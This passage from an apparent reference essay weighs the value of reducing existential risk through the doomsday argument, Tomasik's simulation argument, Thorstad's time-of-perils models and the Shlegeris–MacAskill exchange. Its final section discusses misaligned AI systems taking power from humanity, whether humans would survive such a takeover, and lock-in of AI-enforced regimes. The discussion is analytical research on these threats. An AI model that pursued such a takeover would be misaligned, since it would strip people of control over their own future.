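From a starting point of 50%, the shift makes the act about 250 times less valuable. From 95%, it only roughly halves the value. Above about 97%, the shift makes the act more valuable, because it magnifies the remaining risk and therefore the gain from removing it. So accepting the shift doesn't always make preventing extinction less worthwhile than it seemed.

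A good reason to reject this order of calculation is that it counts the large population that would follow a successful act as evidence that the act won't succeed. Bostrom shows how strange this is with a story about Adam and Eve, the first two people, who know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. If Eve conceived, they would be the first two people out of billions, which is so improbable that the chance of a child must be less than one in a billion. Under the self-sampling assumption, with all observers in the reference class, the serpent is right, even though nothing about Eve's body has changed.

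We can instead apply the shift first, to the world as it would be without the act. An act that raises the prior chance of survival from 95% to 96% prevents one in five of the extinctions that would otherwise happen. The shift raises the probability of extinction to about 98%, so preventing one in five of these extinctions adds nearly 20 percentage points to the chance of survival. The expected gain is about 20 trillion people, roughly 40 times the figure in the table. In this order, the shift makes the act more valuable because there is more risk to reduce.

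Bostrom explains such cases by noting that an act can be a sign of something without causing it, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. In another of his stories, a world government in 2100 fears a series of violent gamma-ray bursts. It resolves to found enough space colonies to multiply the total human population if any burst happens. Under the self-sampling assumption, it can then be confident that the bursts won't happen, although its plan doesn't affect the stars. Some theories of rational choice recommend the plan because adopting it would be good news. Theories that consider only what an act causes may give no stable answer. Bostrom finds that, on one view of causation, the government should do whatever it first expects itself to do.

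The same instability affects the value of preventing extinction. The gain of 20 trillion people applies to someone who expects *not* to act. Someone who expects to act has to count the rescued histories as long ones, which the shift makes a thousand times less probable, so the gain is only about 24 billion people. Thomas's principle avoids this problem. If the act raises the known chance of survival by one percentage point, our confidence in survival should also rise by one percentage point, and the gain remains 1 trillion.

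### Doomsday dampening

Tomasik has used the doomsday shift to compare work on the distant future with help for people and animals alive today, and he calls the result "doomsday dampening". In his example, there is a 50% chance that all self-aware life will end very soon and a 50% chance that the total number of minds will eventually reach 1,000 times the number so far. He counts everyone up to now as one chunk, so the long future brings the total to 1,000 chunks.

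Work on the present can affect one chunk. Tomasik supposes that our influence on the future is 5% as strong as our influence on the present, so work on a long future is worth 1,000 × 5% = 50 chunks if that future happens. If the chance of a long future is 50%, the expected value is 25 chunks, compared with one for work on the present. But if we treat our early position as a random draw, the probability of the long future falls to about 0.001. Work on the future is then worth 0.05 of a chunk, and work on the present is 20 times better.

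A larger future would not help, because its probability would fall as fast as its size grew, much as under the leverage penalty. These two changes would cancel out, so the comparison would depend on our influence, which is weaker over distant events.

Tomasik didn't regard this as settled. He gave the self-indication assumption a probability of around 50%. Under that assumption, the chance of a long future stays at 50% and work on it is worth 25 chunks. Even someone who gave the assumption only a 4% chance, and averaged over the two possibilities, would expect to do more good by working on the future.

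He later noticed that the dampening is also much weaker if the universe contains many civilisations. Suppose we knew that half of them last and half die early. A civilisation that lasts has as many early people as one that doesn't, so if we found ourselves early, we would still have a 50% chance of being in one that lasts. Being early is evidence about our future only because we don't know what share of civilisations last, and it makes a small share more likely. If every share is equally likely beforehand, the odds that our own civilisation will die early are about 6 to 1, instead of 1,000 to 1. Work on the future is then worth about 7 chunks, which is again more than work on the present.

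### Short-lived simulations of our time

Tomasik's other argument is compatible with a vast future. It starts from the possibility that most people in our position live in simulations with no long future to influence. Tomasik points out that these people can still help those around them, so short-term help may be more important than it appears.

He measures this with the ratio of *L*, the expected impact of work on the far future, to *S*, the expected impact of short-term help. Let *E* be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two. Let *N* be the amount that an average civilisation creates after it begins to spread through space, and let *F* be the share of *N* that occurs in detailed simulations of planets at our stage. For every original planet with experience *E*, simulations contain *NF*, so our chance of living on an original planet is *E*/(*E* + *NF*).

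Short-term help affects *E*, whether or not we are simulated. Work on the far future matters only if we are on an original planet, and is then worth *N* × *T* × *D*. Here *T* is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience, and *D* is a discount for how hard it is to influence the far future reliably. Multiplying by the chance that we are on an original planet, and dividing by *E*, gives

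*L*/*S* = *TD*/(*E*/*N* + *F*).

Without simulations, *F* is zero and the ratio grows in proportion to *N*. With simulations, the ratio can never exceed *TD*/*F*, because the number of simulated people grows with the size of the future.

Tomasik chooses rough inputs, which he sets higher than his median guesses because extreme possibilities contribute so much to an average:

- *T* is 10,000. This would be true if just 0.01% of future experience were a hundred million times as intense as ours.
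- *D* is one in a thousand. He allows a factor of ten for not knowing whether an act will help or harm in the long run. He allows another factor of a hundred because later generations, or the AI systems that follow them, may not keep the values we pass on.
- *F* is one in a million. He supposes that one part in 10,000 of future experience belongs to simulations of the past, and that 1% of these cover the period just before a civilisation spreads into space.

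The ratio is then 10,000 × 0.001/0.000001, or ten million in favour of the far future. Tomasik thinks that *E*/*N* may be less than 10⁻³⁰, and at 10⁻³⁰ the ratio without simulations would be 10³¹. The simulations therefore reduce the ratio by 24 orders of magnitude, but it still strongly favours the far future. With his values for *T* and *D*, it would favour the far future whatever the value of *F*, because *TD* is 10 and *F* cannot exceed 1. Short-term help is better only if future experience is less intense than he supposes or the far future is harder to influence. With *T* at 1 and *F* at 1%, for example, short-term help would be ten times better.

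One objection is that we may not be in a simulation. Suppose there is a 99% chance that nobody ever runs such simulations, and a 1% chance that Tomasik's figure for *F* is right. Under the self-sampling assumption, we then have at least a 99% chance of living on an original planet, and the ratio remains about 10³¹. Tomasik replies that a person's choice determines what all their copies do. If the simulations exist, there are about 10²⁴ simulated Earths for every original, and anyone who does a good deed here also does it on all of them. Even a 1% chance of this multiplies the expected value of short-term help by 10²², which reduces the ratio to about a billion.

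The self-indication assumption gives the same answer, since it favours the possibility with far more people in our position. Thomas argues for a similar conclusion in a separate paper on simulations. As Harris explains it, the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as the *expected* number of simulated people for each unsimulated one, so even a small chance of an enormous number can make those odds high. Using the self-indication assumption to dismiss the doomsday argument therefore makes Tomasik's simulation argument much stronger.

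Harris also describes a difficulty with this step. Our universe appears to be more than ten billion years old and to have been lifeless for most of that time. Few simulations would really contain such a long lifeless period, though many might contain people to whom the past looked that way. So there may be few simulated people in our position if our evidence is that the universe *is* old, but many if our evidence is only that it *looks* old.

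The simulations might also last a long time, giving the people in them futures of their own to influence. Most simulated experience would then come after the stage we are at, so *F* would be tiny and the ratio would again be very large. Tomasik expects short simulations to be more common, because a civilisation can run many of them with the computing power that one long simulation needs, and because most computer processes today are brief. But he admits that *F* could be anything from nearly 100% to less than 10⁻¹⁵. At 10⁻¹⁵ the ratio would be 10¹⁶, a billion times his central figure of ten million. Nobody knows what such civilisations would want to simulate, so his figure illustrates how the ratio works but is not a usable estimate.

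Other objections concern the value of the copies. If simulated people have no experiences, helping them does no good. Tomasik answers that most minds in a vast future would probably be digital too, so anyone who dismisses simulated people should also care less about that future. Some people think a thousand identical experiences matter little more than one. This would reduce the value of short-term help much more than the value of a varied future. Tomasik rejects this view because, in an infinite universe, every possible experience probably happens somewhere already, so the view would imply that nobody can do good or harm by causing one to happen again.

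His discount *D* also suits some long-term aims better than others. Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering, and would probably prefer that nobody settled space. He has in mind spreading concern for animals and digital minds, which later generations could abandon. He notes that efforts to prevent extinction are less likely to be undone in this way. If they avoided the problem entirely, the factor of a hundred would disappear, and the ratio would rise from ten million to a billion.

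## What changes if risk is high now and low later

When risk is constant, a higher risk gives people more danger to remove but shortens the future they gain by removing it. These effects cancel, so the value of removing the danger doesn't depend on the level of risk. On the time of perils view, risk is high now but low later, so people now have a lot of risk to remove and those who survive can expect a long future.

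*High risk, low reward* models this with a risk of *r* per century that lasts for *N* centuries, including the present one, and then drops permanently to a much lower level, *q*. As before, each century is worth *v*, every catastrophe is an extinction, and someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk alone. The gain is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

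The first term covers the perilous centuries and never exceeds *fv*, the gain from the same action under constant risk. Any astronomical gain must therefore come from the second term. In that term, *fr* is the rise in humanity's chance of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) is the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, and *v*(1 − *q*)/*q* is the value of the safe period.

Suppose the risk is 20% now and 1 in 10,000 per century later, and the action removes 1% of this century's risk. If the perils end with this century, the formula simplifies to *fvr/q*. The action raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, and survival is worth 10,000 centuries, so the gain is 20 centuries. Under a constant risk of 20%, the same action would gain 0.01 centuries. But if the perils last twenty centuries, humanity has only a 1.4% chance of surviving the other nineteen, and the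 gain falls to about 0.3 centuries.

The table shows the gain in centuries for other combinations. It rescales Thorstad's figures, which are for a 10% cut, and adds a column for perils that last one century.

| Later risk per century | *N* = 1 | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
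| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 16 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Thorstad concludes that a time of perils can make the stakes astronomical only if the perils end soon and the later risk is very low. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so spending heavily to survive the weekend makes sense. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

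If the perilous period is long, a higher present risk can again make the action less valuable. For a given *N*, the second term is largest when *r* is 1/*N*. With twenty perilous centuries, removing 1% of this century's risk gains about 1.9 centuries if the risk is 5%, but only 0.3 if it is 20%.

Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century may not count as very low. At that rate humanity would last a million years on average, and a commenter on Thorstad's 2022 forum post about the model pointed out that it would have practically no chance of lasting ten billion. An even chance of lasting one billion years would require an average risk of about 7 in 100 million per century.

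### One dangerous century among thousands

In the example with a gain of 20 centuries, one dangerous century comes before an average of ten thousand safe ones, and we happen to live in the dangerous one. MacAskill's low prior counts against this kind of coincidence. The expected gain therefore also depends on how likely the perils are to end soon.

Let *c* be the credence, or degree of belief, that the perils last only for this century and that the risk afterwards is *q* per century. Suppose that otherwise the risk stays at *r* for ever. The expected gain is then

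*fv*[(1 − *c*) + *cr/q*].

This formula and the calculations based on it are original to this reference. The formula assumes that this century's risk is *r* in both cases, that the same effort removes the same fraction of it, and that every century has the same value. It leaves out longer periods of high risk, smaller falls in risk, and the possibility that risk will rise.

If risk is 20% now and 1 in 10,000 later, the second term in the brackets equals the first when *c* is about 1 in 2,000. A safe future then contributes as much to the expected gain as a dangerous one, though it is far less likely. If *c* is 1%, the action is worth 21 times as much as under constant risk, and if *c* is 10%, it is worth about 200 times as much.

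A credence of 1 in 2,000 doesn't sound like much to ask for. But the lower the later risk, the longer the safe period and the more exceptional our century has to be. A safe period with risk *q* lasts 1/*q* centuries on average. If the one perilous century were equally likely to fall anywhere in a future of that length, the prior chance that it is ours would be about *q*. Evidence with a Bayes factor of *K* would raise this chance to about *Kq*, provided that *Kq* is small. Putting *Kq* in place of *c* turns the second term into

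*Kq* × *r/q* = *Kr*.

The gain no longer depends on the later risk or the size of the future. The table shows how this changes the gain from removing 1% of a 20% risk, measured in centuries.

| Later risk per century | Credence fixed at 1% | Credence of 100 times the later risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20,000 | 0.21 |

The right-hand column uses a Bayes factor of 100, which statisticians call decisive. Removing *all* of this century's risk would then be worth about 21 centuries, however safe later centuries might be. This is far more than the one century it would be worth under constant risk, but it isn't astronomical.

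So a time of perils restores the enormous stakes only if our credence in it falls more slowly than the later risk does. If we treat all centuries as equally likely to be the perilous one, credence and later risk fall together. But someone who thinks danger naturally comes early in a civilisation's history can keep their credence *c* at 1% even when the safe period is a thousand times longer.

### Shlegeris's reply to MacAskill

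Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in a reply to MacAskill that danger naturally comes early. He begins with what someone should conclude if they thought this century was typical.

MacAskill's 2019 draft gave humanity a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. If every century were equally dangerous, the risk per century would have to be about one in a billion to give humanity that chance. Shlegeris suggests that nuclear weapons alone might pose a risk of 0.1% a century. For humanity to still have a 0.01% chance, at most about 9,200 of the ten billion centuries could be that dangerous, or roughly one in a million.

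He thinks it is more reasonable to start from the risk we observe than from the possibility of a very long future, because we know more about the dangers around us than about the chance of such a future. If we expect later centuries to be like this one, we should conclude that humanity probably won't last more than a thousand centuries, rather than that present risk is almost zero.

By itself, this argument leads back to constant risk and small stakes. Shlegeris also acknowledges that it doesn't apply to MacAskill's revised article, which makes no assumption about how likely a long future is.

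Shlegeris also argues that if humanity has a vast future, it is already astonishing that we are among the first 100 billion people. About a tenth of those people are alive today, so being in the most important century would be only about ten times as surprising as being this early. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we are pivotal should therefore demand almost as much evidence that we are early. Shlegeris thinks their suspicion should make them doubt that we are early humans with a long future ahead. They might conclude that the future is short, or that we live in a simulation.

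Another participant in the discussion put numbers on this. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ people will ever live. A random person has a 10⁻⁹⁰ chance of being among the ten billion most influential and a 10⁻⁸⁹ chance of being among the 100 billion earliest. For someone who knows they are among the earliest, the chance of being among the most influential is

10⁻⁹⁰/10⁻⁸⁹ × Pr(early, given influential) = Pr(early, given influential)/10.

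If there is a 10% chance that the most influential people come early, an early person's chance of being one of them is 1%. The total population cancels out of the calculation, so this chance doesn't have to shrink as the future grows.

Shlegeris gives several reasons to expect the decisive times to come early. A small population of early humans could have died out after a volcanic eruption. A civilisation spread across the universe would mostly live in regions that can no longer interact with one another, so no single disaster could destroy it. In between, people may invent weapons that could kill everyone before they invent ways to protect themselves. A civilisation that survives this period could last for a very long time.

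MacAskill accepted the calculation but denied that he had ignored how early we live. His prior applies before a person knows when they live. Learning that they live early, on a single planet and in a period of rapid growth, should then raise their estimate enormously. He put his own probability for the hinge claim at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called that range "very made-up and very unstable".

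He also denied that his prior implies anything about the level of extinction risk this century. People today might have little influence because the risk will stay high for many centuries, because it will be higher later, or because nobody yet knows how to reduce it.

MacAskill's main reason for not going above 1% is that being early is no reason to single out this century. Hunter-gatherers and medieval farmers lived earlier still, yet he doubts that they could have done more good than we can. In his published article, he compares us with an educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and knew of no existential risk that anyone could reduce. Influence has grown since then, mostly because knowledge has, and he expects both to keep growing.

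Shlegeris replies that influence can't keep rising forever if it comes from existential risk, because that risk must eventually fall almost to zero for humanity to have a very long future. He agrees that this decade may not be the most important one, but he thinks this is likely enough to be the most important *century* to justify working on specific dangers now.

The low prior is also a problem for MacAskill's preference for investing. Shlegeris points out that people who live early can let their money grow for longer than almost anyone after them, so they have an extraordinary opportunity after all if they can use it to shape the distant future. MacAskill answers that saving can be the right choice even for people who don't live at the best time in history to save. If someone could give money away in any of seventy years, and one of those years is by far the best for giving, they should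 save in the other sixty-nine.

The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. MacAskill said in the same exchange that the evidence is strong enough to justify caring mainly about the long-run future, but he doubts it is strong enough to show that altruists should spend their resources now.

Putting MacAskill's probability into the formula gives only a rough comparison, because the hinge claim is not quite the same as a time of perils that lasts one century. If *c* is between 0.1% and 1%, and later risk is 1 in 10,000, removing 1% of this century's risk gains between 0.03 and 0.21 of a century. If later risk is 1 in a million, the gain is between 2 and 20 centuries. So even though MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is unlikely, his probability can support a very large expected gain, provided it doesn't fall further when later risk is assumed to be lower.

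### Growing wisdom

Anyone who expects the danger to pass needs to explain why it would. Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Toby Ord hopes that wisdom will catch up. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Humanity as a whole might acquire them through better institutions even if individual people stayed much the same.

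Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why this growth should be fast enough, or how it would cut risk 2,000-fold, from 20% to 1 in 10,000. On greater unity, he notes that several countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people. If such a country acted for all of humanity instead of for its own citizens, it would care about at most 20 times as many people, and give existential risk at most 20 times as much importance.

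This calculation limits how much more governments would care about the risk, not how much they could reduce it. If twenty countries each refuse to give up a dangerous weapon because the others might keep it, a binding agreement could remove most of the danger without anyone caring twenty times as much. But Thorstad is right that someone has to show that such agreements are likely and would hold for thousands of centuries.

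Patience raises a similar problem. Some governments have appointed commissioners for future generations or set up citizens' assemblies to represent them. Thorstad accepts that these help with problems such as climate change, but doubts that they could persuade impatient voters to make great sacrifices for people in the distant future. He suspects that voters would reject a government much more patient than they are.

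### Growing wealth

Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments that risk will fall later comes from a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, as people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose if they die, so they should devote a growing share of their work and research to safety.

In the model, existential risk at any time is proportional to

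*C*^*ε*/*H*^*β*,

where *C* is the output of consumer goods and *H* is the output of safety measures. The exponent *ε* sets how quickly consumption raises the risk, and *β* how quickly safety measures lower it. If both exponents are 1, for example, doubling both outputs leaves the risk unchanged. A 2,000-fold fall in risk would need safety output to grow 2,000 times as much as consumption. Aschenbrenner shows that if *ε* isn't much larger than *β*, and the benefit of extra consumption falls fast enough, a society that allocates its resources in the best way will eventually drive risk towards zero. Risk may rise for centuries before that, so its path over time looks like an upside-down U.

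Unlike the appeal to wisdom, this gives a mechanism for a time of perils. In the model, however, consumption causes the risk, whereas most people who think existential risk is high worry about technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Thorstad sees no reason to expect the result to hold if technology replaces consumption as the source of risk, because technology also affects safety.

Safety research can also create new dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to deflect them towards it, and Ord and others think that developing one might do more harm than good. Where that happens, moving more scientists into safety work would not reduce the risk.

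Finally, the model describes what a society should do with its resources, which may not be what it will do. Each country would prefer others to pay for reducing a danger that threatens everyone, and politicians who face an election soon have little reason to protect people who will live in a thousand years. Writers who think existential risk is high usually complain that the world spends far too little on reducing it, so they can't easily assume that it will soon spend the right amount.

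This objection doesn't establish how far actual spending can fall short before the result fails. A rich society that spends much less than it should on safety may still spend more than a poor one that spends wisely. In the model, safety efforts must outpace the growth of danger for a long time, which can happen even if resources are allocated imperfectly.

### Settling space

Sagan and Parfit also thought that settling other planets would make humanity safer. This works well against natural disasters, but Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, out of a total of one in six. Eliminating natural risk would therefore barely change the total.

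MacAskill adds that the danger from asteroids is small even for people confined to Earth. The chance of a collision with a large asteroid is about one in a hundred million per year, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across. Many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans live in more varied places than those mammals did and have advanced technology.

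Most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from human activity. Thorstad asks why someone who could infect every person on Earth with a deadly pathogen couldn't also get it to Mars. People living around distant stars may have years of warning before a danger arrives, but settling there could take many thousands of years. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would probably be gone by then.

A commenter on Thorstad's forum post was more hopeful about space settlement. Elon Musk has talked of a self-sustaining settlement on Mars by the 2050s. The commenter suggested that even if this took a century, the number of settlements might then double every century, with people living on asteroids and in artificial habitats as well as on planets. The commenter also thought an engineered pandemic would have trouble reaching Mars before people there were warned, and then trouble spreading through settlements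 with airlocks and a closely monitored environment. Thorstad thought this rate of expansion was probably too fast, since it would produce over a million settlements in twenty centuries and the nearest star system is more than four light years away. He agreed that settlements would help against disasters such as COVID-19, but was less sure they would help against one designed to kill everyone, such as a virus that spreads unnoticed and becomes deadly only when someone activates it.

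The number of settlements matters less than whether one cause could destroy them all. If six settlements each faced an independent risk of 20% per century, the chance of losing all six in the same century would be about 1 in 16,000. But if there were also a 1% risk per century of a disaster that would destroy every settlement, the total risk would stay above 1% no matter how many settlements people built. Space settlement can therefore make later risk very low only if something else reduces the dangers that can spread between worlds.

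### Other routes to safety

Another commenter on Thorstad's post listed ways to deal with those dangers. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. Better technology could let countries not involved in a nuclear war survive the nuclear winter that follows. Local production could help communities recover when trade collapses. Advanced technology, including AI, might also make political arrangements stable enough to enforce a ban on dangerous weapons for a very long time. The commenter thought humanity had a better than even chance of reaching such a state within a few centuries.

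Thorstad argues that the arguments not based on AI are too weak to support the kind of time of perils his opponents need. He has examined only some of these arguments, and he objects to each separately, but different measures could protect against different dangers. For example, settlements could protect against natural disasters and detection systems against disease. Still, a list of possible protections falls far short of showing that risk would fall to 1 in 10,000 and stay there for a million years, because one serious danger without a remedy would be enough to keep it high.

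The history of risk also gives some support to the idea that risk will fall later. If the risk had always been 20% per century, humanity would have had no realistic chance of surviving the thousands of centuries since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Anyone who thinks the risk is now 20% must therefore believe that it has recently jumped. A commenter argued that, given such a jump, it is no more natural to assume that risk will stay high forever than that it will fall again. Others replied that if large changes are rare, we should expect present conditions to continue. The commenter partly agreed, but still thought this was no reason to consider a fall in risk extremely improbable.

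### Uncertainty about later risk

Since nobody knows which of these protections would work, the later risk itself is uncertain. Suppose that if humanity survives this century, there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% and a 10% chance that it falls to 1 in 10,000. The average later risk is about 18% per century. If the risk were certain to stay at 18% after this century, survival would be worth about 5.6 centuries. But the correct average is

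0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,004.5 centuries.

Averaging the risks first makes survival look about 180 times less valuable than it is. Removing 1% of this century's 20% risk gains about 2 centuries, almost all of which come from the one case in ten where the later risk is low. A commenter on Thorstad's post compared this to a result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman. When people are uncertain how much to discount future benefits, the lowest plausible discount rate determines the average rate over long periods, because at higher rates distant benefits soon count for almost nothing.

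Survival is also evidence that the risk is low. In this example, someone who learned that humanity had survived ten more centuries after this one should lower their estimate of the next century's risk from 18% to about 10%. The estimate would fall to about 2% after twenty centuries and about 0.013% after fifty. It would fall even if the risk itself had never changed, because humanity is much more likely to survive that long if the risk is low. The commenter who made this argument compared it to forecasting a basketball season. If a team expected to win 30% of its games wins more than half of them, it was probably better than people thought, rather than just lucky.

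This filtering can make a long future more likely than a fixed average risk suggests, but it doesn't by itself make acting now more valuable. If the risk has been low all along, there is little to remove today. Uncertainty about whether a high present risk will later fall does make acting now more valuable. The gain of 2 centuries arises only because the present risk is 20% in both cases.

### How small can the credence be?

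The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. To show that the expected stakes are not high, a critic would have to show that a time of perils is vanishingly improbable, not just that the evidence for it is inconclusive.

*Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad 2025) objects that the 1% itself needs an argument. The view requires that risk is as high as 10% or 20% this century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. People can invent endlessly many detailed stories about the future, such as one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and most of these stories must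 have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another.

In a comment on the essay, Yetter-Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works and had used 1% only as an illustration. He also considers a time of perils far more credible than endless carols, with good reason, since people want to survive and will try to reduce the dangers they face, while nobody is trying to bring about the carols. But this is a much stronger reason to expect some reduction in risk than to expect a million years without a dangerous century.

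If the later risk is 1 in 10,000, a 1% credence in a time of perils makes the action 21 times as valuable as under constant risk, while a credence of 10⁻⁵ adds only 2% to its value. If the later risk is one in a billion, even a credence of 10⁻⁵ makes the action about 2,000 times as valuable, but a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ adds almost nothing. So Yetter-Chappell is right that a time of perils can dominate the calculation without being likely, and Thorstad is also right that a credence chosen for a modest fall in risk can't simply be reused when the risk falls almost to zero.

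## What the tradeoff implies for reducing AI risk now

Thorstad's case against a time of perils leaves out AI. People who think existential risk is high often expect advanced AI either to ruin the future or to make it safe. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad describes one way AI might make the future safe, by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. He doesn't assess this possibility because he thinks the answer depends on questions about AI that are difficult to address in one paper. Ord attributes almost two-thirds of this century's existential risk to misaligned superintelligence, so for anyone who shares his estimates, Thorstad leaves the most important case open.

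AI also fits the dilemma less well than other dangers do. According to the dilemma, the future is probably short if risk stays high. But a very long future could follow an AI catastrophe, with AI systems in control instead of humans.

### A takeover could leave a vast future

A pandemic or a nuclear war could leave nobody alive, but if misaligned AI systems took power from humanity, those systems would remain. MacAskill makes this point in a comment on Hutchinson's (2026) essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* He expects AI to spread to the stars in essentially every case where it disempowers humanity. He therefore sees AI safety as a question of "who we want to guide the future", since he thinks there will be a long future either way.

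He thinks there is less than a 1% chance that some event before 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. Even if a pandemic killed every human, he thinks another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. But he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an event before 2100 will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation, and a somewhat lower chance of such an event whose effects people could predict.

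MacAskill also thinks humans would probably survive an AI takeover, with a better than even chance, and perhaps 80% or more, of lasting beyond 2100. Present civilisation needs only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and a small human population would need far less. A few AI systems that cared slightly about humans, or wanted to keep a promise to them or study them, would be enough to keep humans alive. One commenter replied that there are compelling arguments for extinction as the most likely outcome. Another expected a takeover to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. Sparing humanity would take few resources once AI systems were secure, but the resource figure is weaker evidence about the struggle beforehand, when people might still be able to stop them.

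Thorstad's constant-risk model treats every catastrophe as an extinction. He says in a footnote that dropping this assumption would not make reducing existential risk more important. He is right if AI takeovers, like pandemics, could threaten humanity again in every century. In that case, if an AI-run future is worth nothing, the arithmetic is the same as for extinction.

However, humanity may go through the transition to superintelligence only once. Suppose the transition carries a 20% risk of takeover, and a million safe centuries follow if it goes well. Cutting that risk by 1%, to 19.8%, gains 2,000 centuries in expectation. If the same 20% risk returned every century, cutting this century's risk by 1% would gain only 0.01 of a century. So the risk from AI can be high while the stakes are enormous, but only if a good outcome lasts.

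### Whether AI agents count as observers

The prior chance of being pivotal depends on how many observers the future contains. In the earlier example of a 10% chance of extinction this century and a 90% chance of lasting a million centuries, the prior that this century is the most influential was just over 10%. Suppose the 10% risk is instead of an AI takeover, after which AI agents live for a million centuries in the same numbers as people would have. The prior falls to one in a million if these agents count as observers, because both futures then contain the same number of observers, but it stays just above 10% if they don't count.

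Kiely's correction to MacAskill's prior therefore loses most of its effect if AI agents count as observers and takeover is the main danger, because short futures would then be rare. But they could still account for most of the average prior. If there were a 1% chance that all observers disappear this century, the prior would be about 1%, and nearly all of it would come from that possibility.

Nobody knows whether AI agents should count as observers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that there is no accepted test for machine consciousness, so people will probably build vast numbers of AI systems without agreeing on whether any of them are sentient. Even if they were, they would be hard to count, because a digital mind could split into copies that gradually diverge, and someone could restore an earlier version. Counting a thousand nearly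 identical copies as a thousand observers instead of one makes the population a thousand times larger and the prior a thousand times smaller.

Consciousness may also be the wrong test for MacAskill's purpose, which is to decide whether to spend resources now or pass them on. A hostile AI system wouldn't use them for the giver's ends even if it were conscious, while a loyal one might do so without being conscious. On this reading, the comparison excludes the agents in a hostile future, and the prior returns to about 10%.

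Counting the agents also lowers the chance of being pivotal without raising the stakes to compensate. Extinction puts the whole long future at stake, whereas a takeover puts at stake only the difference in value between a long future run by AI and the one humans would have chosen. If the AI-run future is worth a fraction *w* of the human-chosen one, the stakes in the example are 1 − *w* times a million centuries. Multiplying that by the one-in-a-million chance of being pivotal gives 1 − *w* centuries, which is at most one century and only a tenth of a century if *w* is 90%.

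The doomsday shift also depends on the type of catastrophe. Under the self-sampling assumption, our early place in history is evidence for futures with few observers, which makes a pandemic that kills everyone more likely. But if AI takeover and human success would produce equally many observers, the shift doesn't change their relative odds.

### How lock-in differs from extinction

A takeover matters for the whole future only if its effects last. Hutchinson, who has long given priority to preventing extinction, has a strong intuition that the effects of most attempts to influence the distant future fade, often within years. Extinction looks like the clear exception because it is permanent.

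Advanced AI could make other changes more permanent. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, but Hutchinson notes that AI might make rulers immortal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes other mechanisms. A regime could store its values in AI systems and copy them unchanged, much as religions have preserved their scriptures. Automated armies could remove a ruler's need for human supporters. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty that machines would enforce even after both came to regret it.

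Space settlement might make such arrangements harder to undo. According to the same paper, accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would require, at the theoretical minimum, less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first may keep them indefinitely. Hutchinson doubts that the first probes launched would always arrive first, since faster ones might overtake them. She also points out that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AI would bring a lot of it.

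We can treat the durability of lock-in like later extinction risk. Suppose any regime set up this century has a 1% chance per century of losing control, after which it no longer matters who set it up. Its influence would then last 100 centuries on average, so raising the chance of a good regime by 0.2 percentage points would gain at most 0.2 of a century. If the chance of losing control were one in a million per century, the same effort could gain 2,000 centuries. Anyone who claims astronomical stakes for AI lock-in therefore needs to show that it would last an astronomical time, just as Thorstad asks believers in a time of perils to show that safety would last.

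This requirement also applies to preventing extinction. As Ben Millwood remarked in reply to Hutchinson, preventing extinction now only delays it unless the risk later becomes permanently very low. He added that if space settlement makes humanity safe, it may make ideas and social structures just as likely to last. Someone who believes in permanent safety therefore already believes that one outcome of this period can last almost for ever, and can't easily dismiss the idea that others might.

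### AI as a way out of the time of perils

*High risk, low reward* asks how risk could fall to roughly 1 in 10,000 per century and stay there. AI offers better answers than those Thorstad examined. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that surveillance could find people trying to make bioweapons, and that machines could verify and enforce a ban on such weapons. They also expect AI to make societies richer, and richer societies spend more on safety. A single institution with these tools could respond to many dangers without a separate remedy for each.

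But according to the same paper, rapid technological progress is likely to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. It could produce new pathogens, much larger nuclear arsenals, and armed drones the size of insects, small enough that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. So AI could start a time of perils as well as end one.

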